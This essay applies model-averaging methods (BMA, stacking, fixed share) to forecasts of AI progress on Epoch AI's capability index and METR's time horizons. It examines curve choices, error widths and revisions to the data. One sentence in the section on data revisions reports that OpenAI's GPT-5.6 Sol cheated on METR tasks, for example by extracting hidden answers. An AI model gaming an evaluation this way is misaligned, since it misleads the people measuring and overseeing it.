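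For stacking, the analyst needs the ratio of the fast model's density to the slow model's for each forecast. This is $e^{d-5}$, so the first three ratios are 0.0067, 0.304 and 2,143. After two forecasts the fast model has lost both times, and any weight on it would have lowered the mixture's score, so its weight is zero. After three, the stacking weight is the value of $w$ that maximises

$$\log(1 - 0.9933w) + \log(1 - 0.6958w) + \log(1 + 2142w)$$

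Raising $w$ reduces the first two terms and increases the third. These effects balance at $w = 0.39$, where the slopes of the three terms are about −1.62, −0.95 and +2.57, which sum to zero. Each later forecast adds one more term.

### The forecast of the jump

The forecast that matters most was made in July 2024 for January 2025. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in between, and the best score rose by 12.67 points. The slow model missed by 9.67 points and the fast model by 5.67. Leaving out the constant that all the forecasts share (−1.6), their log scores were

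$$-\frac{9.67^2}{8} = -11.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{5.67^2}{8} = -4.0$$

The next table compares four ways of combining the two models, each starting from equal weights. The fixed-share rule moves 10% of each model's weight to the other after every forecast.

| Weighting | Weight on the fast model in July 2024 | Score for the jump | Score for the other five forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
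| Stacking | 0% | −11.7 | −3.8 | −15.5 |
| BMA | 0.2% | −10.0 | −2.7 | −12.8 |
| Fixed share of 10% | 13% | −6.1 | −2.9 | −9.0 |
| Equal weights | 50% | −4.7 | −4.1 | −8.8 |

Neither main method predicted the break well, because both relied only on data from a year in which the best score rose by less than 4 points. Those data were strong evidence about the growth rate at the time but contained no information about how a new kind of model would perform. Equal weights gave the jump about 1,100 times the probability density that stacking did.

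BMA lost slightly less than stacking because its weights never reach zero. Its remaining 0.2% weight on the fast model supplied four fifths of the density BMA gave to the jump. Stacking can avoid zero weights by using a weak prior on them, as Yao and colleagues suggested. Adding $\log w + \log(1-w)$ to the stacking objective has the same effect as adding two imaginary forecasts, one won overwhelmingly by each model. With this addition, the fast model's weight in July 2024 would have been 28%, and the mixture would have scored −5.3 for the jump, better than fixed share.

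The fixed-share result also depends on the switching rate. A rate of 10% per half-year implies a break about every five years, which suits a record with one break in three years. At 1%, the score for the jump would have been −8.2.

On the other five forecasts, BMA did best and equal weights did worst. The whole advantage of equal weights comes from one half-year, so a longer calm period before or after the break would have reduced or reversed it.

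### Why BMA moved faster afterwards

The jump added 7.67 points to the fast model's running total, enough to cancel the deficit of 6.19 from the first two forecasts. More generally, since each difference is $d - 5$, the running total after $n$ half-years is

$$(y_n - y_0) - 5n$$

where $y_0$ is the first score and $y_n$ the latest. The scores in between cancel out. BMA therefore favours the fast model as soon as average growth since July 2023 exceeds 5 points per half-year, and the jump raised that average from 1.9 to 5.5. A score that had climbed steadily by 6.05 points every half-year would have produced the same 99.8% in July 2026. With these two models, BMA cannot distinguish such a climb from a slow year followed by a sudden jump.

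Stacking distinguishes a steady climb from the actual record. On a steady climb of 6.05 points, the fast model would win every forecast and stacking would give it all the weight. On the actual record, stacking gives it 65%, because the slow model's density in the first forecast was 148 times the fast model's, and the fast model's later successes don't cancel that out. A mixture protects against both slow and fast half-years. The best fixed mixture, chosen with hindsight, scores −8.7 over the six forecasts, compared with −12.1 for the fast model alone, but it beats equal weights by less than 0.2.

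Stacking weights also depend much less than BMA weights on how much better one model predicts a data point than the other. If the fast model had assigned the jump 20 times the slow model's density instead of 2,143 times, its stacking weight in January 2025 would still have been 35%, but its BMA weight would have been only 4%.

This caution is a drawback if the new regime lasts. Suppose the best score rises by exactly 7 points in every half-year after July 2026. After five more years, stacking would give the fast model only 91% of the weight, and by Geweke and Amisano's rule the slow model would keep some weight for about 85 years.

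### A wider error distribution

The standard deviation of 2 points was an assumption. For a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference in log scores becomes $4(d-5)/\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$ to 4 leaves the winner of each forecast unchanged but divides its lead by four. The fast model's weights are then:

| Date | BMA, $\sigma = 2$ | BMA, $\sigma = 4$ | Stacking, $\sigma = 2$ | Stacking, $\sigma = 4$ |
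|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.7% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| July 2024 | 0.2% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| January 2025 | 81% | 59% | 39% | 52% |
| July 2025 | 79% | 58% | 37% | 51% |
| January 2026 | 98% | 73% | 54% | 68% |
| July 2026 | 99.8% | 83% | 65% | 80% |

With the wider error, the two methods nearly agree by July 2026. BMA's weights become less extreme because each forecast shifts them less. Stacking gives the fast model more weight, since its early misses are penalized less and the mixture needs less of the other model to offset them.

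The scores for the jump improve much more than they could have from any change of weights. On the same scale as before, which includes the penalty for a vaguer forecast, stacking scores −3.6, BMA −2.9, fixed share −2.7 and equal weights −2.3. Even the worst of these is better than −4.7, the best score with the narrow error.

A standard deviation of 4 also fits the whole record better, since the fast model's typical error over the six forecasts was 4.0 points. But nobody could have learned this from the data available in July 2024. The slow model's two errors up to then were 3.0 and 0.8 points, a typical error of 2.2, so the narrower standard deviation still looked right, though it failed soon afterwards.

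An unsure analyst could have listed four candidates, pairing each growth rate with each standard deviation. By July 2024, BMA would have given 57% of the weight to the slow model with the narrow error, 35% to the slow model with the wide error and nearly 8% to the fast model with the wide error. BMA's forecast of the jump would have scored −3.8. Stacking would have given all the weight to the slow model with the narrow error and scored −11.7 again, because neither a wider error nor a faster rate had improved the mixture in the first two half-years. The allowance for breaks in the Treasury bill case had the same problem.

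The weights also depend on the shape of the error distribution. The jump was nearly five standard deviations from the slow model's prediction and nearly three from the fast model's. A normal distribution makes both errors very improbable but the first far more so, which is why BMA's weight on the fast model rose to 81%. A Student's t distribution with the same scale of 2 and four degrees of freedom gives more probability to large errors. Under it, the fast model's density for the jump is only 8 times the slow model's. BMA then gives the fast model 19% in January 2025 instead of 81%, while stacking gives it 32% instead of 39%. By July 2026 the fast model's weight is 91% under BMA and 66% under stacking.

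### Other dates and revised scores

The half-years could just as well begin in April and October. Using the same table of scores and a standard deviation of 2 again, the weights on the fast model become:

| Date | Best ECI | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 126.19 | 0.7% | 0% |
| April 2024 | 126.51 | 0.006% | 0% |
| October 2024 | 136.64 | 1% | 33% |
| April 2025 | 144.63 | 17% | 49% |
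| October 2025 | 150.00 | 23% | 51% |
| April 2026 | 158.55 | 91% | 61% |

In October 2025, more than a year after the first reasoning models, BMA still gives the slow model about three times as much weight as the fast one. With the original dates, it gave the fast model 79% in July 2025 and 98% in January 2026. The results differ because the new record starts in April 2023, just after GPT-4's release, and includes a full year with almost no progress. Since BMA here depends only on the endpoints and the number of half-years, moving the starting point by three months can change its weights a lot. Stacking's weights also change, but by much less.

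Measurement error in the first score has a similar effect. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.78 to 130.06. With the other scores fixed, BMA's weight on the fast model in January 2025 would be 99.9% at the lower end of that interval and 8% at the upper end. The stacking weight would range from about two thirds to one third.

All the scores are also estimates made after 2024, and Epoch AI still revises them. It first listed Claude Fable 5 at 161, according to ProPakistani, but the score in the September 2026 data is 162.48.

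Revisions to the data can even change which method did better at the break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* contains the scores as of December 2025, when Gemini 1.5 Pro's high score was still dated to May 2024. In that version, the best score in July 2024 is 132.32 instead of 130.00, and the gains up to January 2025 are 0, 6.52 and 9.96 points. The second gain is above 5, so the fast model forecasts it better. Stacking therefore gives the fast model 36% of the weight before the jump, while BMA gives it only 3%. Stacking then scores −2.1 on the jump, and BMA scores −4.4.

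With the later scores the order reversed, −11.7 against −10.0. Both versions use the same models and formulas, and the reversal comes almost entirely from the date attached to one score. One short series is not enough to rank the methods, though it can show how the weights respond to a break.

### Growth rates chosen with hindsight

The growth rates also come from the data that the two models predict. A forecaster in July 2023 could have guessed that growth might speed up, but had no particular reason to choose 7 points per half-year. Without a fast model among the candidates, every weighting would have scored −11.7 for the jump. Equal weights on nine versions of the slow model and one fast model would have scored −6.3.

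Even with hindsight, the rates are uncertain enough to change the answer. Epoch AI's bent line for the December 2025 data gives 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, or about 4.2 and 7.7 per half-year. If the original calculation uses these rates and the September 2026 scores, the dividing line between the models rises from 5 points to 5.9, just below the three-year average growth of 6.05 points per half-year. BMA's weight on the fast model in July 2026 falls from 99.8% to 63%, and stacking's falls from 65% to 50%. The 99.8% weight therefore means only that the fast model beat this particular slow model, given this error distribution, not that growth of 14 points a year is 99.8% certain to continue.

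The difference in weights matters for long forecasts. From 162.48 in July 2026, the slow model reaches 174.5 in July 2028 and the fast model reaches 190.5. If the half-yearly errors are independent, each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. The BMA mixture has an average of 190.4 and the stacking mixture has an average of 184.9, but the stacking mixture has two peaks and gives little probability to values near its average.

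A new score has already tested part of this forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The slow model's forecast did not reach 174 until mid-2028. The stacking mixture gave about a 16% probability that the best score would still be below 174 in mid-2028.

If Claude Fable 5.2 still holds the record on 1 January 2027, the gain since July will be about 11.5 points. That would raise the fast model's stacking weight to 73% and its BMA weight to more than 99.999%. But the fast model's forecast would have been too low by 4.5 points, more than twice its standard deviation. Its BMA weight would rise despite this error because the slow model's forecast would have been even further off.

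Part of that gain may come from changes in measurement. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new way of estimating the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points, compared with 161.06 in the September data. A shift of about one point is too small to explain a gain of 11.5. A further acceleration, which neither model allows for, could explain it, as could an unusually large step within the same trend.

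## METR's time horizon: curves that fit alike and forecast differently

METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, the time that skilled people need for a task, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. Forecasters therefore use the time horizon to predict when events will happen, such as the first AI that can do a month of programming work. Analysts have fitted very different curves to the same short record, and METR has since revised that record.

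### From task results to a doubling time

METR estimates time horizons in two stages. It first pays professionals to attempt software tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AIs then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each. For AI $j$ and a task that takes people $t$ minutes, METR fits a logistic curve to the probability of success $p_j(t)$:

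$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$ minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.57, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

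In the second stage, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading AIs' horizons against their release dates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that the first stage does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth. For AIs released from 2019 to 2025, the fitted horizon doubled about every seven months.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the original study's main authors admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The slope can still be fairly precise because the horizons range over several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error in one of them barely changes it. This argument is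 weaker for a recent bend in the trend, because there are few recent points and most of the long tasks have only estimated human completion times.

### Four curves within six points

The LessWrong reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaces the two stages with one Bayesian model. Every task has its own difficulty, which depends on its length plus a random component, and the AIs' abilities follow a curve over time. The post tries four curves and finds these average dates for 50% success:

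| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The dates also depend on how success is defined. If it means an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length, the 125-year dates become August 2034 for the straight line and December 2030 for the quadratic.

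The four leave-one-out (LOO) scores differ by at most about 6 points. Suppose the quadratic leads the straight line by that much, and an analyst uses the LOO totals in the BMA formula in place of log marginal likelihoods. The odds for the quadratic are then $e^6$, or about 400 to 1, which gives it 99.8% of the weight, so "equally good" fits can produce a very lopsided average.

Whether such odds make sense depends on the standard error of the 6-point lead, calculated from the differences between the two curves' scores on each result. This error can be much smaller than the error of either total, because a surprising result lowers both scores. Pseudo-BMA+ takes the lead's standard error into account.

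Stacking responds to the same quantity in another way. If two curves give nearly equal probabilities to every result, the stacking weight of the leader is approximately

$$w \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{s^2}$$

up to a maximum of 100%, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $s$ is the standard error of the lead. This follows from expanding the stacking objective for small differences. For a lead of 6 points, the weights on the quadratic are:

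| Standard error of the lead | BMA formula with LOO totals | Pseudo-BMA+ | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 83% | 67% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 69% | 54% |

Stacking would put the average date for a 125-year horizon in October 2030 with a standard error of 6, and in February 2031 with a standard error of 12. The unadjusted formula would leave it at December 2029 in both cases.

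With 228 tasks and at least 14 AIs, there are more than 3,000 combinations of AI and task, so a lead of 6 points is only about 0.002 per combination. The usual standard error is probably too small for judging such a lead, because it treats the combinations as independent. All of one AI's results depend on its ability, and tasks from the same family tend to be hard or easy together. For the shape of the trend, the effective sample size is closer to the number of AIs than to 3,000.

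Leaving out single results is also an even weaker test here than for a curve through dated points. If an analyst removes GPT-5's result on one task, its other results still show how able it is, so predicting the missing result depends little on the trend over time. A fair comparison would leave out every result of every AI released after a cutoff date. This is leave-future-out validation (LFO) applied to whole AIs, and it would give perhaps ten folds.

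None of the four curves allows a break. With METR's older data added, their scores came within about 3 points of each other, but every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink. A line with a break near o1 might have done better, but the post did not test one. Epoch AI included a line with such a break in its forward test on time horizons, and that line ranked first.

### An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours

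Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading AIs, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, these are typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Growth began to slow on 6 June 2025.

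The gap doesn't give meaningful odds between the two curves, because they were fitted on different scales. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Taken at face value, with normal errors and 15 observations, the gap amounts to 19 points of log score, or odds of about 160 million to one for the S-curve.

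The choice of scale also affects how much each AI counts in the fit. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss counts the same for every AI. When error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about a thousand times as much squared error as one on the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The S-curve could therefore fit the last few AIs closely with almost no weight on the earlier ones.

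An S-curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection, when its growth begins to slow, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. In METR's original figures, the leading horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Half the ceiling is therefore a little over 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about three and a half hours.

Later measurements quickly exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a central estimate above it, although the interval extended well below it. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026, and METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, nearly eight times the ceiling.

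Some of this difference comes from changes in the tasks. METR's larger suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.4 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6, but 27 hours is still five times that. The single S-curve has failed as a forecast, and any method that scored it on later horizons with an error of 5 minutes would have given it almost no weight.

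METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the estimated ceiling was so unstable. While growth still looks exponential, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. An analyst who includes an S-curve among the candidates should give the ceiling a wide prior and average over it, because using only the best-fitting value leaves out nearly all of the relevant uncertainty.

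### A plateau expected after July 2026

Ge and colleagues' main proposal is a different model, in which base ability and reasoning multiply each other:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Both $b$ and $r$ are S-curves, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. The idea is that a new technology can take over as an old one levels off, so successive S-curves can look like one exponential. In the paper's fit, base ability began to slow on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to begin slowing on 6 June 2026. The projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so horizons measured before then can do little to distinguish the two models.

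They tried other functions for the two components and got these errors in the original data:

| Form of the two components | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| S-curves | 204 |
| Flexible splines | 512 |
| Exponentials | 2,875 |

The last row casts doubt on Ge and colleagues' inference from the S-curves' low error that a plateau is more plausible than exponential growth. If the reasoning term is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes a single exponential, and METR's single exponential had an error of only 340. The shape of the curve therefore can't account for an error of 2,875. Most of it must come from the fitting method, which matched the probabilities of success on tasks and not the horizons in minutes.

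The paper does not give the height of the plateau, but a rough estimate is possible. If METR's seven-month trend continues from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon reaches a little over 6 hours in early July 2026. Reasoning would then be about halfway to its own ceiling, so it could at most double the horizon again, to about 13 hours. The 55% adjustment for the new suite would raise that to 20 hours, and any growth left in base ability would raise it further.

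A measured horizon of 27 hours is above both estimates, but METR's intervals for leading AIs have extended by a factor of two or more on each side of the central estimate. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is also evidence against a plateau, though it is weaker evidence if it mostly reflects AIs released before July. The two-part model looks doubtful but is not yet refuted. Its supporters could also say that a new breakthrough had arrived, because its forecast of a plateau assumes that none will. To make that assumption testable, they would have to state in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how likely one is in any year.

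### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is unreasonable to give such a curve more than about 5% of the weight when fitting METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave this curve 45%, exponential growth 45%, and slower growth 10%. It later concluded that 45% was too low for the accelerating curve.

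The two sides largely agree about the data. The AI Futures Project accepts that past horizons hardly distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, and its case for superexponential growth rests on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at every programming task could complete any task that people can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth would have to speed up at some point. The note for METR calls this a good argument, but the argument does not establish when the speed-up begins. Growth could remain exponential until AIs were close to outperforming people at every programming task.

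The second argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so extending the time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. Hilton is not persuaded. The argument could fail if a long task is a chain of equally hard steps and one failure ruins it. In this simple model, doubling the horizon always requires halving the failure rate per step, and nothing makes the later halvings easier.

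BMA has a place for arguments like these, the prior probability of each model. The table shows the weight on an accelerating curve when an exponential is the only alternative:

| Lead of the accelerating curve in log marginal likelihood | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 73% |
| 3 | 51% | 95% |
| 6 | 95% | 99.8% |

A 6-point lead in log marginal likelihood would nearly settle the dispute, while a 1-point lead would do little to resolve it. It is therefore especially important not to treat the 6-point spread in LOO scores as a difference in log marginal likelihood, which would also depend on the width of the prior on acceleration, as it did in the simulations.

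In stacking, a conceptual argument can affect which curves are candidates or the prior on their weights. Neither directly translates Hilton's 5%, because his figure is a degree of belief in a curve and a stacking weight is only a curve's share in a mixture.

Past data can't test the most cautious form of the first argument under either method. The AI Futures Project has also modelled a horizon that grows exponentially up to some length and faster after that. Until an AI reaches that length, this curve is identical to a plain exponential, so BMA leaves their relative weights at their prior values, and every way of dividing weight between them gives the same stacking score. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found something similar for a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, as the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from its prior.

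Even an acceleration that has already begun is slow to show. The AI Futures Project uses a growth factor $d$, the effort needed for each doubling relative to the one before, with a recent central estimate of 0.92. The project measures effort in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, but calendar time makes the arithmetic easier. If the first doubling takes $T_1$ months, $n$ doublings take

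$$T_1\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

months. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. After one year, though, it is only 1.3 times as long as under steady doubling, well within the error of a single measurement. After two years the ratio is 5.5. METR warns that plausible values of this factor can move the date of the first automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

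Hilton's scepticism also applies only if AI is not speeding up AI research, which may no longer be true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main result: progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If it is right, someone who rejects both conceptual arguments can still expect faster-than-exponential growth because AI is speeding up research, an effect that a curve fitted to dates does not represent.

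### When the held-out data change

Like ECI scores, METR's horizons can change after publication, in this case because METR changes the tasks. In early 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its suite, with 228 tasks in place of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons again:

| AI | Original suite, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
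|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new figures lie within the old 95% intervals. But the figures fell for older AIs and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The seven-month doubling time since 2019 did not change, partly because METR kept the old figures for the earliest AIs.

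Revisions like these can reverse the result of a forecast that an analyst has already scored. Suppose that two models start from o3's horizon in April 2025 and forecast GPT-5's in August, 113 days later. The slow model doubles every 196 days and the fast one every 109 days, METR's long-run and post-2024 rates on the original suite. Each has a normal error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. With equal prior probabilities, BMA gives these weights after the one forecast:

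| Data | Slow forecast, minutes | Fast forecast, minutes | GPT-5, minutes | Weight on the fast model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite throughout | 140 | 193 | 138 | 39% |
| Original forecast, revised outcome | 140 | 193 | 214 | 67% |
| Version 1.1 throughout | 180 | 248 | 214 | 51% |

The slow model's forecast almost exactly matched the score METR first published for GPT-5. Against the new figure, the model clearly loses, but partly because the forecast and the outcome are on different scales. Using version 1.1 throughout removes the mismatch and produces a near tie, but it also gives the forecaster a starting value that nobody had in 2025. To measure how a method would have performed in real time, an analyst has to keep the old versions of the data and score old forecasts against outcomes from the same version.

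In August 2025, a commenter in the thread that tdo started took GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached 4 hours by the end of the year. That judgement holds even after a 55% upward revision, which still puts GPT-5 below 40 minutes. At the end of the year, METR's figure for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. The *AI 2027* curve was too steep, but its failure does not rule out gentler accelerating curves.

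Other judgements came too early. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, she had concluded from the estimate for Opus 4.6 that her forecast was much too conservative. Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours in November is close to her original central figure, though it was measured on different tasks. *AGI Progress Journal* projected too high a horizon, more than 60 hours for July 2026, by fitting an accelerating curve to METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which helped bring that estimate down to about 12 hours.

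The largest horizons are now the least reliable. METR warned in May 2026 that version 1.1 could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the record has changed again for the longest horizons, which matter most for forecasts. The scoring rules can matter as much as the tasks. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting a task's hidden answers (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

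The human times are uncertain too, but this affects the level of the trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to include failed human attempts and other sources of error. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The slope could still be biased if METR's stronger testers tended to take on the harder tasks.

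*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* uses a different statistical model, in which a task's difficulty for AIs can depend flexibly on its length. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of leading AIs passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the tasks more than the AIs. A curve fitted to the horizons would carry that growth into its forecast.

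One remedy is to make the error distribution account for revisions to the data. Across the seven AIs in the table of revised horizons, the typical revision was 0.6 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. Over six months, the old and new doubling times of 165 and 131 days give forecasts only 0.3 doublings apart. If the two models in the GPT-5 example include a revision error of 0.6 doublings, the three weights on the fast model become 45%, 57% and 50%. The weights then depend much less on which version of the data the analyst uses.

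Another remedy is to forecast task results directly. Before an AI is released, each extrapolation model can give a probability that the AI will solve each task in a fixed list, and the analyst can score those probabilities when the results arrive. Adding new tasks then can't change an old score, though correcting a faulty task still could. The joint model in the LessWrong reanalysis already produces these probabilities. The analyst should score each AI's results jointly, so that 228 tasks do not count as 228 independent tests of the trend. The list will also become less useful as AIs solve nearly everything on it, and for a while the analyst would need to score forecasts on both the old tasks and their replacements.
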